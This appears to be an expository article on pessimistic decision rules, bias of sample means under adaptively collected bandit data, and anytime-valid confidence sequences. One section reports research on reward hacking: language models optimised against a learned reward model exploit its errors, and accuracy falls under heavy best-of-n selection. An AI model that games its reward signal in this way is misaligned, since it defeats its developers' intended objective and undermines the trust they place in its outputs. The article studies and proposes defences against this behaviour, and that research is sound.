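# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for pessimism under adaptively collected data

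## Acting on a lower confidence bound

Pessimism, in statistics and machine learning, means choosing the option whose value has the highest lower confidence bound, rather than the highest estimate. A lower confidence bound is a number, computed from data, that lies below the true value with at least a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. The idea became established in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn how to act from existing records without gathering more. Researchers have since applied it to language models trained on human judgements.

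The rule is safe only to the extent that its bounds are correct. Textbook formulas for these bounds assume that the amount of data and the plan for collecting it were fixed before anyone looked at the results. But people who run websites or medical trials, or who develop AI, often act on results as they arrive. Confidence sequences, which are designed for this situation, are sequences of confidence sets that are all correct simultaneously, at every time, with at least a stated probability.

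### Bandits, policies and histories

The simplest setting for these questions is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that shows each visitor one headline and records a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each headline is an arm. The records don't show whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so they contain a lot of data about headlines that ran often and very little about the others.

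Usually the site also has some information about the visitor, such as location, before it picks a headline. That information is the context, and a rule that assigns an arm to every context is a policy. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$ in context $x$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the average reward it would earn on future visitors:

$$Q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\mu(X, \pi(X))].$$

If the site ignores context, there is one policy per headline, and its value is that headline's click rate.

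A language model tuned on human ratings fits the same description. The prompt is the context, the answer is the action, and the reward is how good a person finds the answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this way in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns scores that would explain the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers.

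The history at time $t$ consists of the contexts, actions and rewards recorded before $t$. Sampling is adaptive when the choice of the next action depends on this history. A site samples adaptively if it sends more traffic to headlines that have received more clicks, but not if it always splits traffic evenly. A developer also samples adaptively when collecting new ratings on answers from a model shaped by earlier ratings.

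### Coverage, and a bound by hand

Coverage is the probability that a procedure produces a correct confidence bound or set. If many people each applied a procedure with 95 per cent coverage to fresh data, on average at least 95 per cent of them would get a correct bound. Each bound is either correct or incorrect, and its user cannot tell which.

Hoeffding's inequality yields a bound that anyone can compute on paper. Take $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$ and observed mean $\hat\mu$. Then

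$$P(\hat\mu - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated error $\delta$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, and $\hat\mu - \varepsilon$ is a lower confidence bound with coverage of at least $1-\delta$. Suppose 40 of 100 visitors click on a headline. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(20)/200} \approx 0.12$, so the lower bound on the click rate is about 0.28.

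This is a fixed-sample bound, meaning its coverage holds only at one sample size, chosen before anyone sees the data. An editor can rely on the 0.28 after choosing 100 visitors in advance, but not after stopping at 100 because the clicks looked good, even though the calculation is the same.

Comparing arms requires every bound to hold together. The chance that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so it is enough to divide $\delta$ among them. With $k$ arms, and errors in both directions to guard against, the penalty to subtract from the estimate of arm $a$ becomes

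$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of records for that arm. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this penalty in its pessimistic algorithm for bandits. The number of arms matters little: going from 2 arms to 1,000 widens the penalty by about 56 per cent at $\delta = 0.05$. The number of records matters a great deal, since an arm with 10 records carries ten times the penalty of an arm with 1,000.

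### Where a greedy learner loses

A greedy learner computes an estimate $\hat Q(\pi)$ for every policy and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest one. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is truly best. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, split the greedy learner's loss into three parts:

$$Q(\pi^*) - Q(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{Q(\pi^*) - \hat Q(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat Q(\pi^*) - \hat Q(\hat\pi)}_{\text{at most zero}} + \underbrace{\hat Q(\hat\pi) - Q(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error on the chosen policy}}.$$

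The error on the best policy averages out to zero if the estimates are unbiased, because which policy is best does not depend on the data. The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is chosen to have the highest estimate.

The main danger is overestimating the chosen policy. Errors that inflate a policy's estimate also make that policy more likely to be chosen, so the chosen policy's estimate tends to be too high even when every estimate is unbiased on its own. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors, and point out that it can be large when even one arm has very few records.

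In an example from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, the best arm always pays 1/2, and every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the log holds 490 records of the best arm and one record each of ten poor arms. The chance that at least one poor arm paid is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94 per cent. If one did, a greedy learner picks an arm with an estimate of 1 and a true value of 1/4. The three parts of its loss are 0, −1/2 and 3/4, which add up to 1/4. More records of the best arm would not help, because its estimate is already exact.

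With the same log and $\delta = 0.05$, a pessimist subtracts 1.74 from the estimate of each poor arm and 0.08 from that of the best arm. The resulting lower bound is −0.74 for a poor arm whose estimate is high by luck and 0.42 for the best arm, so the pessimist chooses correctly. The greedy rule also fails more generally. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that for any log of 500 records or more there is a bandit in which the data collector picks the best arm at least 90 per cent of the time and the greedy choice still loses close to 0.3 on average.

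### Why a pessimist loses at most twice the penalty

Let $R(\pi)$ be the penalty for policy $\pi$, and let the pessimist choose the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat Q(\pi) - R(\pi)$. Suppose that every bound holds at once, meaning that $|\hat Q(\pi) - Q(\pi)| \le R(\pi)$ for all policies under consideration. Then

$$Q(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat\pi) - R(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi^*) - R(\pi^*) \;\ge\; Q(\pi^*) - 2R(\pi^*).$$

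The first step holds because the lower bound on the value of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is valid. The second holds because the pessimist chose $\hat\pi$ over the best policy $\pi^*$. The third holds because the estimate for $\pi^*$ is below its true value by at most the penalty $R(\pi^*)$. So the pessimist loses at most $2R(\pi^*)$, and this bound does not depend on the penalties on the other policies.

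In the eleven-arm example, this guarantee is about 0.16. The matching guarantee for a greedy learner is twice the largest error bound over all the arms, or about 3.5, which is useless when rewards never exceed 1.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a variant that needs only the lower bounds. If $L(\pi) \le Q(\pi)$ for every policy and the learner maximises $L$, its loss is at most $Q(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$, the gap between the best policy's value and its own lower bound. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy whose value can be estimated precisely from the data. This is useful when the log contains little information about the best policy but plenty about a decent one.

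The proof assumes only that all the bounds hold, regardless of whether the data are independent, how many samples there are, or how the actions were chosen. Jin, Yang and Wang prove the same factor of two for problems with many successive decisions, adding up the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. Their general theorem also assumes that the bounds are valid. Independence and fixed sample sizes matter only for showing that a particular penalty is large enough. The rest of the subject is therefore about making it likely that all the bounds hold under realistic ways of gathering data. For adaptively collected logs, for instance, Jin, Ren and colleagues build the penalty from the probabilities with which the data collector chose each action.

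A penalty can be invalid without any visible sign. If a formula with a nominal coverage of 95 per cent covers only 70 per cent of the time under some way of monitoring the data, the proof's guarantee applies only in that 70 per cent of cases. The bounds also need to hold simultaneously. With 1,000 policies and a separate 95 per cent bound for each, up to 50 bounds may be false on average, and a rule that picks the policy with the highest bound will tend to pick one whose bound is false.

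Pessimism is not the best rule for every log. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the greedy rule and with an optimistic rule that picks the arm with the highest upper bound. In the worst case, all three do equally well up to logarithmic factors. If the log covers only bad arms thoroughly, the optimistic rule does better, because it picks a good arm with few records while the pessimistic rule picks a bad arm with many. Xiao and colleagues still find a reason to prefer pessimism, which needs many records of only one good arm, whereas optimism needs many records of every arm worse than some good one. If 5 of 10 arms are chosen at random to be thoroughly sampled, their upper bound on the loss is smaller for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent.

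When the log comes from a near-expert who picks the best arm well over half the time, copying the most frequent action can do much better than pessimism. Pessimism is therefore best justified when the log's quality is unknown but it probably contains some good behaviour.

### Systems that optimise a learned objective

An AI system trained against a reward model is like a greedy learner with an enormous number of arms, one for each possible answer. The reward model mistakenly scores some answers too high, and a harder search finds more of these errors. The result is usually called reward hacking.

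The theory of RLHF supports this in a simple case. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of $d$ known features. They construct cases where a policy that is greedy on the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people supply. Under the same conditions on the data, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes the same criticism of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its example, one of two answers has a slightly higher but far more uncertain score, and neither method accounts for this uncertainty.

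Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect in a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score as a penalty. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and ended at 81.1 per cent. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from outside the penalty's training data, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent with the reward model alone, and from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent with the penalty.

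These results support penalising uncertainty, but the penalty is not a confidence bound. Prediction error measures how unusual an answer is, and the size of the deduction is not tied to a stated probability of being right. At 512 answers, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 72.5 per cent with a light penalty to 81.0 per cent with a heavier one. Other work measures uncertainty using several reward models, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. The twice-the-penalty guarantee applies to any of these methods only if someone can show that its bounds hold.

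*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. In its model, the danger comes from competence, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount restores good outcomes. A confidence bound addresses only the part of this problem that comes from having too little data. If raters consistently prefer fluent answers to correct ones, more ratings tighten the bound on the wrong quantity.

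Two proposals for more general agents therefore treat novelty as a reason for caution. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) judges its plans by a worst-case estimate of their value and defers to a mentor when the mentor's policy looks better than that estimate. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have the agent model rewards as possibly falling to a large negative number, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects to gain little from an untried scheme and could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops too low. Their proofs assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and the agent's safety is limited by that of its mentors.

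## How adaptive data collection breaks fixed-sample bounds

Past results can affect an estimate by influencing which option an experimenter tries next (adaptive sampling), when they stop and use the data (adaptive stopping), and which option's estimate they report or act on (adaptive choice). A news editor who sends more traffic to the leading headline, ends the test once the winner looks clear, and then quotes the winner's click rate does all three. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separated these effects because they bias estimates in different directions.

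### A fair coin that looks unfair

A fair coin gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so its true mean is 0.5. A player tosses it once, and tosses it again only if the first reward is 1, much as a bandit algorithm returns to an arm that has just given a reward. Half the time the player sees a single 0, and the sample mean is 0. A quarter of the time both rewards are 1 and the sample mean is 1. In the remaining quarter, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the sample mean is 0.5. The expected sample mean is therefore 0.375.

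If the player instead makes the second toss only after a 0, the expected sample mean is 0.625. This is adaptive stopping, because the player quits as soon as the result is good. With no limit on the number of tosses, stopping at the first 1 gives an expected sample mean of 0.69, by Shin and colleagues' formula for coins of any bias.

Adaptive choice can bias an estimate even when every sample size is fixed. If we toss two fair coins once each, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, and report the higher score, that score is 1 unless both coins land tails. It therefore averages 0.75, although each coin's true mean is 0.5.

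In the first two games the player expects 0.75 heads from 1.5 tosses, which is exactly half. Anyone who pooled the tosses of many players would get the right answer. The bias appears because a sample mean gives a run of one toss the same weight as a run of two. Shin and colleagues prove that for any arm, any sampling rule and any stopping rule,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

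where $N$ is the number of times the arm was sampled, provided its expected value is positive and finite. If high averages tend to come with large samples, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. In the first game the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.125. In the second game only the sign of the covariance changes.

A companion paper by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, adds a fourth kind of adaptivity called rewinding, in which an analyst goes back to an earlier point in the data because the results looked best there. A player who always tosses twice and then reports the better of the two running averages gets 0.625 on average, the same as a player who stops early.

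### Repeated looks at a 5 per cent test

Medical statisticians measured the damage from adaptive stopping long before anyone ran bandits on websites. A significance test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference to find, if the researcher runs it once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 what happens when the researcher runs the same test again after each new pair of patients and stops at the first significant result. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures:

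| Pairs of patients, with a test after each | False alarms, normally distributed outcomes | False alarms, yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The rates for yes-or-no outcomes start lower because a small sample of such outcomes can produce only a few significance levels, most far from 5 per cent.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) extends the figures for normal outcomes to both fewer and more looks. Two looks give 8 per cent false alarms, five give 14 per cent and 1,000 give 53 per cent. The rate climbs slowly because each look shares most of its data with the one before. With unlimited looks a false alarm is certain, because the standardised difference keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

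These are also failure rates for confidence intervals, since a 95 per cent interval misses the true value exactly when a 5 per cent test would reject that value. A pessimist uses only the lower end of the interval. By symmetry, that end is too high at some look in at least half of the failures. The chance of this is at least 9.7 per cent over ten looks and at least 18.7 per cent over 100, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single look. If a change has no effect, a developer who looks up to 100 times and would ship it as soon as its lower bound rises above zero has at least an 18.7 per cent chance of shipping it.

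Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock argued that waiting for every patient's result would be inefficient and generally considered unethical, so he proposed a stricter test at each look. In his example, a lymphoma trial, 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination responded, against 23 of 67 on the other. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level by an ordinary test, but with five planned looks each test had to reach the 1.58 per cent level, and this one did not. Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

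His correction requires researchers to fix the number of looks in advance, but confidence sequences remove this restriction. Even the basic warning took decades to spread. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit a two-page note from 1974 with bringing it to doctors. They report that many systematic reviews are still updated without adjustment.

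### When the bias is negative and when it is positive

Bandit algorithms mostly resemble the first coin game. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves that under two conditions, the sample mean of every arm is, on average, at or below its true mean. The first condition, Exploit, requires that if the algorithm would pick an arm, it would still pick it if that arm's sample mean were higher and everything else, including its number of samples, were the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, requires that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's rewards do not affect which other arm it picks. With only two arms, Exploit is enough. The theorem also requires finite true means, and it applies to a fixed arm at a round chosen in advance. The bias is zero only if the number of times the algorithm picks an arm does not depend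 on that arm's rewards.

Both conditions hold for many standard algorithms, including the greedy rule, $\epsilon$-greedy (the greedy rule with occasional random picks), and lil'UCB, which picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

The proof relies on the algorithm correcting overestimates more than underestimates. When an arm's early rewards are high by chance, the algorithm samples it more, and the new rewards pull its average back towards the true mean. The algorithm samples an arm less if its early rewards are low by chance, so the low average remains.

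Nie and colleagues give an example in which a greedy learner tosses two coins once each, then gives the third toss to the coin that did better, or to the first coin if they tie. When both coins are fair, their formula gives each an expected sample mean of 0.4375. In simulations with three arms, they found that the bias of the best arm soon faded under lil'UCB but levelled off under the greedy rule, which can permanently stop choosing the best arm after poor early results.

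*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* gives a more general theorem that also covers adaptive stopping and choice. Imagine that someone has written down, before the experiment, every reward that arm $k$ would pay on its first pull, its second pull and so on. Now raise one of those rewards, leave everything else alone, and see what happens to

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{k \text{ is the reported arm}\}}{N_k},$$

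where the numerator is 1 if the analyst reports arm $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $N_k$ is the number of pulls of arm $k$ when the experiment stops. If raising a reward can only lower this ratio or leave it unchanged, for every arm that might be reported, the reported sample mean is at or below the truth on average. If raising a reward can only increase the ratio or leave it unchanged, the reported mean is at or above the truth on average. The theorem requires each arm to have a finite true mean, and each arm that might be reported to have at least one pull and a finite expected number of pulls. For bounded rewards, the condition on the expected number of pulls is unnecessary.

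The effects of the three kinds of adaptivity can be read off the ratio:

- An algorithm that samples an arm more after higher rewards increases $N_k$, so the bias is negative.
- An experimenter who stops sooner after higher rewards reduces $N_k$, so the bias is positive.
- An analyst who is more likely to report an arm after higher rewards increases the numerator, so the bias is again positive.

Each of these statements assumes that the other two steps ignore the rewards. When an experiment combines these steps, only the whole ratio determines the sign of the bias. lil'UCB is usually used to find the best arm. It stops once one arm has many more pulls than the others combined, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues show that the ratio can then only rise with higher rewards, so the reported mean is too high on average, although the same algorithm gives every arm's mean a negative bias at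 a fixed round.

### The same arm, chosen or rejected

Opposite errors can offset each other in an average over all possible outcomes. In the three-toss game, suppose the player reports whichever coin has the higher sample mean at the end. Each coin's sample mean averages 0.4375, but the reported mean averages 0.6875 and the rejected coin's averages 0.1875. The greedy third toss lowers both coins' estimates on average, but selecting the higher mean raises the reported estimate by more than that.

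*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) extends the sign theorem to cases like this. It allows any event determined by the collected data, not just the event that the analyst reports arm $k$. If the event's indicator divided by $N_k$ can only rise when a reward rises, the arm's sample mean is biased upwards conditional on the event, and if it can only fall, the bias is downwards.

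One of their applications is sequential halving, which samples all the surviving arms equally in each round and then drops the worse half. At a fixed budget, every arm's sample mean is too low on average, both over all outcomes and when the procedure rejects the arm, but it is too high on average when the procedure selects the arm. Applying a theorem about negative bias to the selected arm would therefore wrongly suggest that its sample mean tends to be an underestimate.

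Estimates for rejected options can also be biased. Suppose a company tests a prototype until its average revenue crosses a preset line, and drops it if that has not happened by a deadline. Over all outcomes, the final average tends to be too high. Among dropped prototypes, however, it tends to be too low, because the company dropped them for having low averages. Lowering their estimates to correct for the overall bias would therefore tend to increase the error.

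### How large the sampling bias is

Knowing the sign does not settle whether the bias matters. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated its size for UCB1, a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is the number of pulls of that arm so far. The second term is a bonus that encourages the algorithm to try arms with few pulls.

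The covariance formula is enough for a rough estimate of the bias. Let $T$ be the total number of rounds, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and $f = \sqrt{2\ln T}$, so that an arm pulled $n$ times has a bonus of $f/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the arm's average is too high by one standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. UCB1 keeps the arms' scores nearly equal, so it pulls this arm until its bonus has fallen by about the same amount, which requires $n$ to grow by a proportion of about $2\sigma/f$. By the covariance formula, this dependence of the sample size on the average produces a bias of about $-2\sigma/f$ standard errors.

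If $m$ arms tie for best, they compete for a nearly fixed total number of pulls, which reduces the effect by a factor of $1 - 1/m$. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting formula is exact in the limit:

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard error}} \approx -\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln T}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The bias of a tied-best arm, measured in standard errors, therefore shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. For two fair coins, it is about 13 per cent of a standard error after 1,000 rounds, and halving it would take $10^{12}$ rounds.

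This becomes a practical problem when arms are tied for best. When a single arm is best, UCB1 soon gives it nearly every pull regardless of small fluctuations, and its bias is negligible. An inferior arm's bias shrinks at the same slow rate in $T$, but the arm receives only about $\log T$ pulls, so its estimate is imprecise anyway and the bias is small beside the ordinary error. A tied-best arm receives a fixed share of the pulls, so an analyst would expect its estimate to be accurate. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very nearly tied arms behave the same way.

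More exploration reduces the bias but increases the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. For algorithms of this type, when at least one arm is inferior, the expected standardised error of any arm that is not the unique best shrinks as one over the square root of the regret, so halving the bias means roughly quadrupling the regret.

### What a pessimist should worry about

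Wang and colleagues also calculate how the bias affects tests when rewards are normally distributed. With three tied-best arms, $\sigma = 0.99$ and 1,000 rounds, a test for whether an arm's mean is below some value has a false alarm rate of 6.8 per cent instead of 5. After 10,000 rounds the rate is still about 6.6 per cent. A false alarm here is equivalent to a 95 per cent upper confidence bound falling below the true mean. The corresponding error rate for the lower bound falls to about 3.2 per cent, and in a two-sided interval the two distortions cancel to first order.

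Reward-seeking sampling therefore makes the upper bound more likely to fail, but not the lower bound, which is the one pessimism uses. A simple case shows why this effect goes beyond averages. Suppose an algorithm keeps pulling an arm only while the arm's total reward after $n$ pulls stays above a preset threshold $b_n$, up to some maximum number of pulls. The lower bound computed after $n$ pulls is false if the total exceeds some value $u_n$. For any fixed $n$, this happens with probability at most $\delta$.

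Let $n_0$ be the first $n$ at which the line $b_n$ lies above $u_n$, treating the line as infinitely high at the maximum number of pulls. If the algorithm abandons the arm at some $n < n_0$, the total is at most $b_n \le u_n$, so the bound holds. If it abandons the arm at $n_0$, the bound fails only if the total exceeds $u_{n_0}$. If it continues past $n_0$, the total at $n_0$ was above the line and therefore above $u_{n_0}$. Every failure therefore requires the total to exceed $u_{n_0}$ at the single fixed time $n_0$, which has probability at most $\delta$. This argument is not a general proof, because in a real bandit the line also depends on the random rewards of the other arms, but the figures for UCB1 are consistent with its conclusion.

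An experimenter who stops when the running total rises above a threshold ends the experiment when the lower bound is most likely to be too high. This is the repeated-looks problem, and it gets worse the more often the experimenter checks the total.

Choosing among arms also makes the pessimist more likely to rely on a false bound. In the example with three tied-best arms, the highest of the three lower bounds is false whenever any of them is, because the true values are equal. Each bound fails about 3.2 per cent of the time, and the errors are nearly independent, so a pessimist who picks the highest bound acts on a false one about 9 per cent of the time. Dividing $\delta$ among the arms, as in the pessimistic rule for bandits, fixes this because the analyst knows how many arms there are. Dividing $\delta$ equally among looks works only if the number of looks has a limit. Without a limit,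 later looks must get ever smaller shares so that the total never exceeds $\delta$.

The reassurance about sampling also depends on the sampler's goal. As in the second coin game, a tester who retests only the items that failed gets estimates that are too high.

*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* gives a more extreme example. An algorithm draws one reward from a standard normal arm, whose true mean is 0. If the reward is further than 1.96 from 0, the algorithm never samples that arm again. Otherwise it samples the arm forever. The expected number of samples grows without limit, yet with probability 5 per cent the estimate stays at its extreme first value. In a long experiment, the usual 95 per cent interval then covers the true mean only about 90 per cent of the time, because it always misses after an extreme first reward and misses 5 per cent of the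 time otherwise. The lower end of the interval is above the true mean in nearly 5 per cent of experiments, about twice the intended rate.

### Why some sample means never become normal

Many textbook confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. When some bandit algorithms collect the data, the average does not become approximately normal, however long the experiment runs.

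Suppose two arms have equal true means and normal rewards. An experimenter samples both equally in a first batch, then gives all of a much larger second batch to the arm with the higher sample mean. Each arm has a 50 per cent chance of missing the second batch, which leaves it with the lower of the two first-batch estimates. If it is selected instead, the second batch largely determines its final estimate. Its standardised error is therefore a mixture of two distributions, with an average of −0.28. A 95 per cent upper bound fails 7.4 per cent of the time and a 95 per cent lower bound 2.6 per cent. Making both batches larger does not help, because each arm is still equally likely to lead after the first.

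Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that the ordinary estimates are not asymptotically normal under standard bandit algorithms when no single arm is best. They warn that intervals that assume normality can contain the true value less often than their stated level, and propose an estimator that treats each batch separately and is asymptotically normal.

The usual condition for sample means to behave well is stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, state it as follows. An algorithm is stable if, for each arm $a$, there is a non-random number $n^*_{a,T}$ such that

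$$\frac{N_{a,T}}{n^*_{a,T}} \to 1 \text{ in probability} \quad\text{and}\quad n^*_{a,T} \to \infty,$$

where $N_{a,T}$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. In a long experiment, that is, the sample sizes become almost predictable. The accumulated noise in an arm's rewards, divided by $\sqrt{n^*_{a,T}}$, then has a normal limit, and replacing the predicted sample size with the actual one makes no difference. If the sample size stays random, it can remain entangled with the noise, as it did in the two-batch example.

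UCB1 is stable because its bonus grows relative to the standard error as $T$ increases, so luck has less and less effect on the number of pulls. This growth is very slow, so a stable algorithm can still leave a noticeable bias after thousands of rounds.

MOSS, a relative of UCB1 with a better worst-case guarantee on regret, replaces the bonus with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{0, \ln(T/(Kn))\}}{n}}$$

for $K$ arms. This bonus falls to zero once an arm has had an equal share of the pulls, $T/K$. When all the arms tie, each approaches that share with a bonus of about one standard error or less. Luck of ordinary size can then shift a substantial fraction of the pulls, even in a very long experiment. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight of its variants are unstable, and their simulations show sample means that are visibly not normal.

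They left open whether a stable algorithm could also have the best possible worst-case regret. According to Wang and colleagues, Chen and Lu have since shown that every algorithm with the best worst-case regret has large fluctuations in its sample sizes in some problems.

Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, can be stable or unstable depending on the arms. In the simulations of *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025), the sample sizes settled near predictable values when two arms had means one unit apart. When the means were equal, each arm's share of the pulls remained random. The paper stabilises the algorithm by inflating the variance it uses when sampling, and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) does so by making the algorithm more optimistic. Both changes must be made before data collection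 starts, so they cannot help someone who inherits a log from an unstable algorithm.

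## Confidence sequences

A fixed-sample bound has a separate guarantee for each sample size. Let $C_t$ be the confidence set that an experimenter computes from the first $t$ observations, and let $\mu$ be the true mean. An ordinary interval satisfies

$$\text{for each } t:\quad P(\mu \in C_t) \ge 1-\delta,$$

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

$$P(\mu \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

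Suppose 100 laboratories run the same long experiment and compute a 95 per cent interval after every observation. With ordinary intervals, about five are wrong at any given moment, but which five changes over time, and eventually every laboratory has been wrong at least once. With a confidence sequence, on average at least 95 laboratories are never wrong.

In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) simulated ordinary confidence intervals and confidence sequences at the 90 per cent level. The chance that the ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once started at 10 per cent and quickly grew, while for the confidence sequence it never exceeded 10 per cent.

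Numbers $L_1, L_2, \dots$ form a lower confidence sequence if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them lie below $\mu$. The highest lower bound so far is then also valid, so the pessimist never has to lower a bound when new data arrive. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this. As Ramdas (2025) points out in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, the intersection of all the ordinary intervals so far eventually becomes empty.

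### Stopping times and hindsight

A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far, such as "stop when the lower bound rises above zero". A bound is anytime-valid if it has its stated coverage at every stopping time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that this requirement is equivalent to the definition of a confidence sequence.

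If the chance of the bound ever being wrong is at most $\delta$, then the chance of it being wrong when the experimenter stops is also at most $\delta$, whatever the stopping rule. This is because a bound that is wrong at the stopping time has been wrong at least once.

Conversely, suppose the bound is valid at every stopping time, and consider the rule "stop the first time the bound is wrong". This rule is a stopping time because $\mu$ is a fixed number, even though an experimenter who doesn't know $\mu$ couldn't follow it. Under this rule, the experiment stops with a wrong bound exactly when the bound is wrong at some time, so the probability that the bound is ever wrong is at most $\delta$.

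The first half of the proof holds even if the stopping rule depends on future data. A confidence sequence therefore remains valid even when an analyst goes back and chooses the time at which the results looked best.

### A gambler's wealth and Ville's inequality

To build a confidence sequence, a statistician needs to limit the chance that a random process ever crosses a line. The standard tool comes from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never borrows, and has wealth $M_t$ after $t$ games. If every game is fair or unfavourable, then

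$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] \le M_t.$$

A process with this property is a supermartingale. If the two sides are always equal, as when every game is fair, it is also a martingale. The gambler may use past results to decide how much to bet, but cannot see the result of the next game.

Ville's inequality applies to any supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative:

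$$P(M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

For example, a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair casino has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. The inequality cannot be improved in general, because a gambler who stakes the whole pound on one fair bet that returns £20 has exactly a 5 per cent chance of winning.

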